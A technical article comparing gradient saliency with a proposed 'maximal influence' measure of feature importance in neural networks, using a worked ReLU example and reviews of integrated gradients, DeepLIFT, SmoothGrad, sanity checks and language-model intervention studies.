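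Saturation can also come from the output layer. In a two-class classifier with the other logit fixed, the gradient of the probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the logit. At a logit of 4, $p$ is 0.982 and the factor is 0.018. This shrinks every feature's saliency by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking at one input, but it makes features look less important in confident predictions than in uncertain ones.

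The gradient and the maximal influence rank features identically if the function is linear and every feature can move equally far. With weights $w_i$, the local maximal influence is $|w_i| d_i$, where $d_i$ is the distance from the current value to the farther end of the range, so if the distances are equal, the ranking depends only on the weights. If the distances differ, the rankings can differ even for a linear function. In an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, a black pixel with a weight of 2 can change the output by 2, while a mid-grey pixel with a weight of 3 can change it by only 1.5.

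Gradient saliency and maximal influence are much more likely to rank features the same way when the allowed changes are small. If each feature can move by up to $r$ in either direction, and no feature's slope changes by more than $c$ per unit of distance, then each maximal influence is within $cr^2/2$ of $r$ times the absolute gradient. Both measures therefore rank two features in the same order if their absolute gradients differ by more than $cr$.

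A ReLU network has no such $c$, because its slope jumps, but we can calculate directly when the gradient's ranking becomes wrong in the example. If every feature can move by at most $r$, with $r$ no larger than 0.5, the local influence of $x_2$ is the smaller of $10r$ and 0.3. The influence of $x_1$ and of $x_3$ is zero up to $r = 0.1$ and then $4(r - 0.1)$. The gradient ranks $x_2$ first, which is correct as long as $r$ is below 0.175. Above that value, $x_2$ has the least influence of the three.

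### Attempts to repair the gradient

Several methods are designed to account for changes beyond the immediate neighbourhood of the input. These are their scores at the same input. For replacement, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a negative score means that the current output is lower than the one it's compared with.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0 | 10 | 0 |
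| Gradient times input | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Replacement by 0 (deletion) | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Replacement by 1 | −2 | −0.3 | −1.6 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.1 | 0.96 | 1.97 | 0.96 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.2 | 1.45 | 0.99 | 1.45 |
| Integrated gradients or DeepLIFT, compared with all zeros | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients or DeepLIFT, compared with all ones | −2.18 | −0.30 | −1.82 |
| Local maximal influence | 2 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

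Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's current value. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a linear estimate of the effect of setting the feature to zero. The product is still zero wherever the gradient is zero. It also depends on which value of the feature counts as zero. If someone recorded $x_2$ as its difference from 0.02 and adjusted the network to match, the score would fall from 0.2 to 0, while the gradient and the maximal influence would stay the same.

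Deletion sets the feature to zero or another baseline and reruns the network. The result is a real causal effect and therefore a lower bound on $L_i(x)$, but it covers only one replacement value. Deleting $x_1$ has no effect because lowering $x_1$ keeps the first unit off. Replacing it with 1 produces the full change of 2.

If the output never changes direction as a feature rises, testing both ends of the feature's range gives the exact local maximum. Without that guarantee, testing only the ends can miss the maximum, as a coarse sweep missed the peak in the version of the network with a fourth unit.

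SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues proposed in 2017, averages the gradients at many copies of the input with random noise added. For $x_1$ in the example, the average is 4 times the probability that the noise switches the first unit on. The amount of noise takes the place of the allowed range. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, $x_2$ still ranks first, but at 0.2 it ranks last. The averages for $x_1$ and $x_3$ are always equal because the two features have the same slope at every input, although $x_1$ can move farther and so has more influence.

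Positive and negative slopes can also cancel when SmoothGrad averages them. With the fourth unit, the output rises and then falls, and SmoothGrad's score for $x_2$ at a noise level of 0.1 drops from 1.97 to 0.27. The local maximal influence is 0.3 with or without that unit.

#### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' method, integrated gradients, adds up slopes along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the current input:

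$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

By the chain rule, the output changes along this line at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \partial f/\partial x_i$. Integrating from 0 to 1 shows that the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, one replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues needed 20 to 300 points to get within 5% of the integral, and 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend comparing the total score with $f(x) - f(x')$ and adding points if the two aren't close.

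This resembles the integral for a finite change, but here all the features change together. If the baseline differs from $x$ only in feature $i$, the two integrals are equal. The local maximal influence is therefore the largest absolute integrated gradient over all these baselines.

With an ordinary baseline, each score averages an input's effect over several contexts. Chattopadhyay and colleagues take $f = ab$ with the baseline $(2, 2)$. The score for $a = 3$ is about 3.5 if $b = 5$ and about 51 if $b = 100$, which they call misleading because $a$ and its baseline are the same in both cases. The scores differ because raising $a$ from 2 to 3 changes the output by $b$, and the score averages that effect as $b$ goes from 2 to its current value. For $b = 100$ the average is 51, while the effect in the actual context is 100.

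The advice on baselines doesn't solve the problem in the example network. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that represents an absence of signal and has an output near zero, such as a black image. The input $(0, 0, 0)$ has an output of 0, but the first unit stays off between there and the current input, so $x_1$ and $x_3$ score zero. Starting from $(1, 1, 1)$ gives the same ranking as the maximal influences. But the score for $x_1$ then has a magnitude of 2.18, which is more than $x_1$ can change the output by itself, because $x_3$ changes at the same time.

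In another of their examples, a feature scores zero despite having a large influence nearby. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$ with the baseline $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value along the entire line. But lowering $x_2$ to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

Integrated gradients moves all the features together, which is sometimes an advantage. In the OR function with both inputs on, the gradient and the local maximal influence of each input are both zero. Integrated gradients with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ gives each input 0.5, which correctly indicates that they matter together.

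Integrated gradients appealed to people partly because it was claimed to be the only method of its kind that satisfies a set of reasonable axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that two later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove four new versions. One of these uses three other axioms along with completeness, which is a rule for dividing the difference between two outputs among the features. Maximal influence is the largest change a feature can cause in the output, not a share of a difference, so this proof doesn't show that integrated gradients measures it.

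#### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT (Shrikumar and colleagues) runs the network on the input and on a reference input. For each unit, it divides the change in the unit's output by the change in its summed input, and uses this ratio in the backward pass instead of the unit's derivative. Multiplying the result for each feature by the feature's difference from its reference value gives scores that add up to the total change in the network's output.

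One example is a small network whose output is 0.5 at the reference $(0, 0)$ and 0.1 at $(-1, -1)$. Both gradients are zero at $(-1, -1)$ because a unit has switched off, but DeepLIFT splits the output change of −0.4 between the inputs in the ratio 1 to 2. In the example network with a reference of all zeros, the first unit is off at both inputs, so its ratio is zero and $x_1$ gets no score.

For networks with one hidden layer and a linear output, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients always agree. The sum entering each unit changes at a constant rate along the straight line, so the unit's average slope on the line equals DeepLIFT's ratio. In deeper networks they can differ, and DeepLIFT's scores can then depend on how someone wrote the network. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two networks that compute the same function. For non-negative inputs, one calculates

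$$\max(0,\; x_1 - 1 - x_2)$$

and the other

$$\max\big(0,\; \max(0,\; x_1 - 1) - x_2\big).$$

At $(3, 1)$ with a reference of $(0, 0)$, DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. Maximal influence can't differ between the two networks either, since it depends only on the function a network computes. If both inputs can vary from 0 to 3, each input has a local influence of 1.

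#### Scores for the constants

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, argue that no method that gives each input feature a single score can guarantee two desirable properties at once. The first is that, in a piecewise linear network, the scores stay the same within each linear piece, as gradients do. The second is completeness, meaning that the scores and the input together determine the output. No method can guarantee both because a linear function of $n$ features has $n$ weights and a constant, and $n$ scores are too few to specify all $n + 1$ numbers.

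They illustrate the conflict with a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, $3x_1 + x_2$ when both exceed 1, and 0 otherwise. The gradient is $(3, 1)$ at both $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(4, 4)$. Integrated gradients from zero gives $(2.5, 3.5)$ at the first point and $(10, 6)$ at the second, so the inputs' ranking reverses. The function has jumps, which no ReLU network can have, and these jumps increase the difference between finite changes and slopes. At $(4, 4)$, lowering either input to 1 reduces the output from 16 to 0, although the slope for $x_1$ is three times the slope for $x_2$.

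Their solution is to score the network's constants as well as its inputs. For a ReLU network with constants $b$, the output is exactly

$$f(x) = \nabla_x f \cdot x + \nabla_b f \cdot b.$$

For $1 - \max(0,\; 1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, this method assigns the output of 1 to the first constant and nothing to $x$. It needs no baseline, but its scores don't show that lowering $x$ to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

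Maximal influence has neither of the two properties, so the impossibility result doesn't apply to it. It can vary even within a linear piece. For $f = x$ between 0 and 1, the local influence is 1 at either end and 0.5 in the middle, because $x$ can change by at most 0.5 from the middle.

### The largest gradient in the data

An older measure has a name very close to maximal influence. Zurada (1994), in *Neural Networks Modeling for Yield Enhancement in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, includes a paper with Aleksander Malinowski and Ian Cloete that calculates the gradient at every training record and combines the results in three ways: the root mean square, the average absolute value and the maximum. The maximum is the "maximum sensitivity":

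$$S_i^{\max} = \max_{n} \left| \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x^{(n)}) \right|,$$

where $n$ runs over the training records. Xiang and colleagues' measure of the same name is a different quantity, because it is a finite change and not a slope.

Zurada and his co-authors wanted to remove unnecessary inputs and retrain a smaller network. Using the maximum protects inputs that matter in only a few records, which an average might hide, but they warn that a few noisy records can make an unimportant input look significant. In a test with 20 inputs and 500 records, all three summaries ranked the inputs in the same order, but the maximum left no gap between them clear enough for their rule to remove any. They preferred the root mean square for their own work. More than twenty years later, Kusy and Kowalski's *Modification of the Probabilistic Neural Network with the Use of Sensitivity Analysis Procedure*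 still described the maximum as frequently used.

The maximum sensitivity over records covers many starting points, but it still measures an infinitesimal change at each one. If the training data for the example network cover the whole range of inputs, the maximum sensitivities are 4, 10 and 4, while the global maximal influences are 4, 0.5 and 4. Maximum sensitivity ranks $x_2$ first because it does not measure how far the slope extends.

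When features have different scales, Zurada and his co-authors multiply each sensitivity by the width of the feature's range and divide by the width of the output's range. This extends the slope across the feature's full range, as if the network were linear. All three features in the example have the same range, so the scaling does not correct their ranking.

The measure can also be too low. If no training record has $x_1 + x_3$ above 1, the maximum sensitivity of $x_1$ is zero, although $G_1$ is 4. The largest slope in the data is neither an upper nor a lower bound on $G_i$, unlike the slope bound, which uses the largest slope over all allowed inputs. This is because the slope may be steeper between records, and a slope that is steep at a record may be steep only over a very small range of inputs.

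### When a gradient is enough

A gradient is the right measure when the changes in question are small. If a sensor can misread each feature by up to $\epsilon$, the output can be wrong by up to about

$$\epsilon \sum_i \left| \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \right|.$$

In the example with $\epsilon = 0.02$, this gives 0.2, which is exact because no unit switches on or off. The gradient's sign also shows which way to move each feature to raise the output, so it's the natural guide for a search or for slight tampering. A saliency map and $L_i(x)$ both lose the sign because they take the absolute value.

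A gradient can be computed without choosing a range or a baseline, which is convenient when neither has an obvious value. But ranking features by their gradients assumes that each one moves by the same small amount in its own units. *NeuralSens*, a software package that summarises gradients over a dataset, therefore comes with a warning to normalise the inputs first. Maximal influence depends on the same kind of assumption but makes it explicit, because the person measuring has to state each range.

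Gradients have another advantage when inputs depend on one another, because calculating them only at real records avoids testing impossible combinations such as pregnant men. *NeuralSens* gives this as one reason to prefer them to sweeping a feature across its range. However, networks that make almost the same predictions can have different derivatives, contrary to the article's claim that any network that predicts accurately enough will have the same ones, however it was trained. Adding a sawtooth ripple 0.001 high with slopes of 10 and −10 along $x_1$ would change no prediction in the example by more than 0.001, but it would change the gradient for $x_1$ from 0 to 10 or −10. The local maximal influence of $x_1$ would change by at most 0.001.

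Maximal influence is also steadier than gradient saliency as the input changes. When $x_2$ increases from 0.0499 to 0.0501, its gradient drops from 10 to 0, while its local influence rises only from 0.499 to 0.5.

Using the gradient as a first filter, and measuring maximal influence only for the features with the highest saliency, would save compute, but at the usual input it would keep $x_2$ and discard the two features with the most influence. For large changes, a safer filter is to set each feature to both ends of its range, which takes only two runs per feature.

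## Experimental tests of gradients against interventions

In the example network, we can work out every feature's maximal influence by hand and see where the gradient goes wrong. Nobody can do that for a network with millions of weights, so researchers have developed other ways to test importance scores. Every test needs a standard for correct scores, and methods whose formulas resemble that standard tend to do well.

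### Functions with known answers

The most direct test uses a function whose influences we already know. A single counterexample can prove a method wrong, as the flat region around $x_1 = 0.4$ does for the gradient. But the result depends largely on the choice of function. The gradient ranks features perfectly on a linear function whose features can all move equally far, but it ranks the least influential feature first on the example network.

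We can also test whether a method gives the same map for two networks that classify the same images identically. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) uses two such networks for handwritten digits, one receiving pixels between 0 and 1 and the other receiving the same pixels shifted to between −1 and 0. The gradients are the same for both. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline give different maps, because zero means black in the first network and white in the second. Integrated gradients gives matching maps if the baseline is a black image in both. Maximal influence passes this test as long as the allowed range shifts with the pixels. A method that gave every pixel the same score would also pass, so passing doesn't show that a method's scores are right.

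Researchers can test a method on a realistic network with a known correct answer by training the network to output a chosen class whenever a small patch appears in the image. A good method should then highlight the patch. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that the network may learn only part of the patch, in which case a method that correctly highlights only that part would get a lower score.

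### A weather-like system with known equations

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, take their standard from physics. They use the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified model of convection in which small differences in the starting state can grow quickly:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z.$$

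A ReLU network with three hidden layers learned to forecast the three variables 0.25 time units ahead, and its forecasts explained 99.99% of the variance. The equations also give the exact derivatives of the true forecast with respect to the starting state. Higgs and colleagues substituted these derivatives for the network's own in the formulas for the gradient, gradient times input, and integrated gradients, which gave them a reference for each of three families of methods.

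The experiment compared the scores from seven methods with these references at 500 states. Scores had the same sign as their own family's reference in 90% to 100% of cases, and the same sign as another family's in 65% to 76%. The sizes of the scores differed more, with correlations to the reference of 0.86 to 0.99 within a family (excluding one method that ignores negative contributions) and 0.19 to 0.33 across families.

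Higgs and colleagues conclude that the families answer different questions and don't approximate one true explanation. That seems right, but the design can't show which family is best, because each reference is one family's formula applied to the true equations.

For the plain gradient, this tests the network rather than the method. Backpropagation computes the network's derivatives exactly, apart from rounding, so if they differ from the true ones, the network has learned the wrong derivatives. For six of the seven methods, scores agreed best with their own reference in regions where small disturbances grow much faster in some directions than in others. Forecast errors were slightly larger in those regions (rank correlation 0.23). In calmer regions, errors hardly grow, so a network can forecast well there even with the wrong derivatives.

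### Predicting new interventions

An explanation of influence should help predict what changing a feature will do. To test this, one calculates each feature's influence score, sets features to values the method did not use, and checks whether changing high-scoring features affects the output more than changing low-scoring ones.

This test is the closest to how people use explanations, but its result depends on the size of the new changes. In the example network, small changes would confirm the gradient's ranking, while changes drawn from the full range would contradict it.

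*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what scores from complete and linear methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, can predict. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the baseline output, or minus the average baseline output if there are several baselines. It is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

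A case with one input shows where the problem comes from. Compare these two functions at $x = 1$, with a baseline of 0:

$$f_a = \max(0,\; 2x - 1), \qquad f_b = 2x - 4\max(0,\; x - 0.75).$$

$f_a$ and $f_b$ both go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at $x = 1$, so any complete method must give $x$ a score of 1 in both. But a small increase in $x$ raises $f_a and lowers $f_b$. Because of linearity, the same can happen to a single feature in a network with many features.

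The theorem generalises this. Suppose someone sees only a feature's score and has to decide between two possible behaviours of the output near the current input, such as rising and falling. Specificity is the worst-case probability of recognising the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the same for the second. For every complete and linear method,

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

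which is no better than guessing at random.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that part of the baseline lies outside the interval. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour inside the interval with simple piecewise linear functions outside it. Moderately sized ReLU networks meet this condition. The theorem therefore concerns the worst case over all these models, and scores could still be informative for the networks that training usually produces.

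The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients, because they aren't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove separately that gradients can identify whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the changes are small enough. They state this as if one size of change were small enough for every differentiable model, which can't be right without a limit on how quickly slopes change. For any fixed size, some differentiable model has a zero gradient at the input but rises steeply within that distance.

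Maximal influence isn't complete either, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. One of the tasks that Bilodeau and colleagues consider is to decide whether the output stays constant as a feature rises by up to $\delta$, or changes by at least $\varepsilon$. Computing the local maximal influence exactly solves this task, because the influence is zero in the first case and at least $\varepsilon$ in the second.

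Bilodeau and colleagues propose running the network many times as a remedy. Suppose a pixel can rise by 0.05 and the slope never exceeds 1. Three runs spaced 0.015 apart will detect any output change of at least 0.01, because the output can't change that much and return between runs. They estimate that for ten pixels that can change together, about 20,000 runs would detect such a change more than 90% of the time.

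The experiments also covered five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks trained on each. For each feature, the network was run at 20 values within 10% of the feature's range on either side of its current value. The experiments then tested whether each method's scores could predict which direction of change raised the output on average, and which features made it vary most. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and SmoothGrad did much better on some tabular datasets, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

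The results were similar when the changes ranged from 1% to 50% of the feature's range, so they don't seem to depend on using such small changes, which might favour gradients. The poor results on images are harder to interpret because they cover only ten pixels per image, and a single pixel usually has little effect on the output.

### Deletion and insertion

A deletion curve shows how quickly a prediction falls as features are removed, starting with the highest-scoring one. Removing a feature usually means setting it to a fixed value such as black or grey. An insertion curve starts from an empty input and restores the features in the same order. A good ranking should make the deletion curve fall and the insertion curve rise quickly.

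These curves measure the effects of real interventions, but only for the chosen replacement value. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) notes that this favours features whose current values are far from the replacement. If the replacement is black, an explanation can omit a dark-coloured dog without getting a lower score.

The example network has the same problem. The output starts at 0.2, and the table gives it after each replacement:

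| Order of replacement | Replacing with 0 | Replacing with 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $x_2, x_1, x_3$ (highest gradient first) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 2.5, 4.5 |
| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ (highest maximal influence first) | 0.2, 0.2, 0 | 2.2, 4.2, 4.5 |

If we replace features with 0, the gradient's ranking looks better because the output falls immediately, but if we replace them with 1, ranking by maximal influence changes the output faster.

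Scores computed by deletion have an even clearer advantage, because they measure the drop caused by removing one feature, which is the first step of the deletion curve. No other ranking can do better at that step, although another ranking may do better at later steps if features interact.

Hsieh and colleagues propose replacing the fixed value with a search for the smallest change to a set $S$ of features that alters the predicted class. A good explanation should select features for which this change is small and omit those for which it is large. This avoids the bias towards bright pixels, but it measures the size of the change needed to alter the class, not how much the features can change the output.

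Hsieh and colleagues use gradients to search for the smallest change, so an influential feature in a flat region may appear unimportant. They also design explanations to optimise their new criterion, which gives those explanations an advantage when they are judged by it. Maximal influence would have the same advantage in any test based on the largest change found.

### Randomising the weights

In 2018 many people still judged saliency maps by whether they looked sensible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test that doesn't require knowing the correct map. The test destroys what a network has learned and checks whether the saliency map changes, as it should if the map explains what the network learned.

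They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working towards the input, and compared the maps before and after. The networks included Inception and smaller classifiers of digits and clothing. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

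| Method | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Gradient | passed |
| GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer | passed |
| Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU | failed |
| Guided GradCAM, the product of the previous two | failed |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | mixed |

Guided backpropagation gave almost the same map for a random network as for a trained one, and its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. As blocks of layers were randomized, the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input lost their pattern of positive and negative scores almost immediately. When the signs were ignored, however, the outline of a bird remained visible even after several blocks had random weights.

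*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes passing this test as necessary for any explanation method. Passing is not enough, since scores calculated from the weights by a meaningless formula would also change with the weights. The gradient passed, but it can miss most of a feature's influence.

It's also unclear how much a correct map should change. For a linear function, setting pixel $i$ to zero changes the output by $|w_i x_i|$. Black pixels therefore have no deletion effect whatever the weights are, and a correct map of deletion effects keeps the outline of a white digit on a black background. A map of maximal influence can also keep traces of the image, because a mid-grey pixel can change by only half as much as a black or white one. So the test favours methods like the gradient, which for a linear function does not depend on the image.

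*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results depend on the images. Its tests put two objects in each image and train one network to recognise the first and another to recognise the second, so a good map should highlight whichever object determines the label. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation passed. This weakens the case against guided backpropagation, but the original experiment still shows that the method can produce a convincing map of a network that has learned nothing.

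### Interventions inside language models

Three recent studies compare gradients with interventions in language models. All three intervene on internal activations, not on inputs, so they don't measure how much any word in the text influences the output.

Two of them use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) scores each feature by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the output with respect to it, which approximates the effect of setting the feature to zero. The paper compares this method, GradSAE, with ranking features by activation alone.

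They tested it on Gemma 2 9B, an instruction-tuned language model, using reading-comprehension questions that it had answered correctly. These are the percentages of answers that remained exactly right after they set the top-ranked features to zero:

| Features set to zero | Ranked by GradSAE | Ranked by activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 95% |
| 10 | 51% | 92% |
| 20 | 39% | 85% |
| 30 | 38% | 75% |
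| Half the number active at the last token | 31% | 53% |

So gradients add a lot of information about which features matter. But GradSAE's score estimates the effect of deleting a feature, and this test only deletes features, so it doesn't show how well GradSAE would rank features if they were set to other values. Setting the lowest-ranked features to zero left at least 98% of the answers correct under both rankings, so GradSAE was no better at identifying unimportant features.

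In a second experiment, Shu and colleagues replaced the values of the top features with those from a different question about the same passage, to try to make the model answer that question instead. With ten features replaced, it did so 8.0% of the time when the features were selected by GradSAE and 4.6% when they were selected by activation alone. GradSAE again did better, but the replacement seldom worked.

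*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studies the same model when it is instructed to give false answers about factual statements. The paper ranks 16,384 internal features in two ways. One ranking uses the average size of the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". The other uses how closely each feature aligns with the weights of a probe, a simple classifier that reads truthfulness from the activations. The two rankings share only 12 of their top 100 features.

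Tiwari and colleagues then removed sets of features and counted how often the answer flipped. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that only the probe ranked highly flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The answers remained valid throughout.

These results show that a feature can help read truthfulness from a model without much affecting the model's answer. They are weaker evidence for the gradient, because the comparison has no group of features that ranked highly only by gradient. Another set of 16 features, chosen by their contributions to the probe's output, flipped 17.6%. That selection takes account of how active each feature is and the gradient ranking does not, which matters because removing an inactive feature has no effect, however steep its gradient.

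The flip rate peaked at about 96 shared features and then fell, because some additional features pushed the answer the other way. By contrast, the maximal influence of a set never falls as the set grows.

The third study tests directly how far a local approximation extends. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, call the local sensitivity of a model's output to movement in some direction its "capacity". If the activations move by a distance $\alpha$ in direction $v$, the predicted change in the distribution over next tokens, measured by relative entropy, is

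$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, v^T G\, v,$$

where $G$ combines the gradients of all the logits at the current activations, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

They compared this prediction with the actual change in four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using 64 random directions and 14 distances from 0.3 to 128, and report close agreement. Some agreement is inevitable because the prediction grows about 180,000-fold from the shortest distance to the longest, and the actual change also tends to grow with distance. Comparing different directions at the same distance would be a stricter test.

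The effects of moving in random directions may also be unusually easy to predict. Each direction changes many units slightly, so sudden bends in individual units could average out. A large change to one feature can push a few important units across their thresholds, which is how the gradient fails for $x_1$.

The definitions in all three studies also apply to inputs, because the activations at one layer are the inputs to the rest of the network. We could therefore define the local maximal influence of an internal feature in the same way. However, their numerical results don't apply to inputs, because setting an internal feature to zero may create a state that no text would produce, and an allowed range is much harder to choose for an activation than for a pixel or an applicant's income. Words are also discrete, so replacing one may take the network well beyond the region that a gradient describes.

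### The missing comparison

No published study seems to compute the maximal influence of individual inputs, with upper and lower bounds, and compare it with gradient saliency on the same network. Chattopadhyay and colleagues used average effects in their comparison, and the work on verified explanations compares sets of features and their sizes.

*Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022) is the closest work. Its method, EVA, uses a verifier to bound how far any other class's score can rise above the predicted class's score when all pixels vary within a small distance. EVA then recalculates the bound with a group of pixels held fixed, and measures the group's importance by how much the bound drops.

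We can apply the same idea to the example network by calculating how much fixing one feature reduces the largest possible change in the output. At the usual input and over the full range, the reduction is 2.4 for $x_1$, 0.3 for $x_2$ and 2 for $x_3$, the same order as their local maximal influences. The two measures can differ, however. When both inputs to an OR function are off, either input alone can change the output by 1, but fixing one leaves the other free to make the same change, so both reductions are zero.

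Fel and colleagues compared EVA with gradient saliency and other methods on standard benchmarks and report state-of-the-art results. However, they also prove that, under certain assumptions, EVA selects the best possible features for one of these benchmarks, the smallest-change test of Hsieh and colleagues. EVA's guarantee applies to each of the two bounds but not to the difference between them, so the importance score can be too high or too low if one bound is much looser than the other. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) considers a version of EVA that uses random sampling without a verifier, and rates it below the original because it has no guarantee.

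The missing experiment would not be difficult for small networks:

1. Train several ReLU networks on tables with about ten features, and several more on handwritten digits.
2. Choose a series of allowed ranges, from 1% of each feature's range to all of it.
3. Compute each feature's exact local maximal influence by checking the breakpoints. For a few of the smallest networks, use a verifier to bound the global maximal influence too.
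4. Compute the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and the larger of the two changes from setting a feature to the ends of its range.
5. For each allowed range, compare the rankings and record the largest influence among the features that each method would have discarded.

If the experiment only tested which measure best predicts the largest change, maximal influence would do best by definition. We don't know how often the gradient misses an influential feature in trained networks, or how large the allowed changes must be before it does. We can't learn this from the example network, because we designed it to make the gradient fail.

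A fairer test would also replace each feature's value with values from other records, then check which measure best predicts the average change. Neither maximal influence nor the gradient is designed to predict this average. If gradients predicted it as well as maximal influence, there would be little reason to compute maximal influence, which takes more computation, when only typical effects matter.

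Bilodeau and colleagues' existing runs could provide a first test of whether gradients predict maximal influence. The runs include the output at 20 values of each feature, and the largest change among these outputs is a lower bound on the feature's local maximal influence within that range. The Lorenz-63 system could provide another test because it has only three inputs and known equations. Varying each input over a realistic range, in both the equations and the network, would show whether the network has learned the right maximal influences and whether its gradients predict them.
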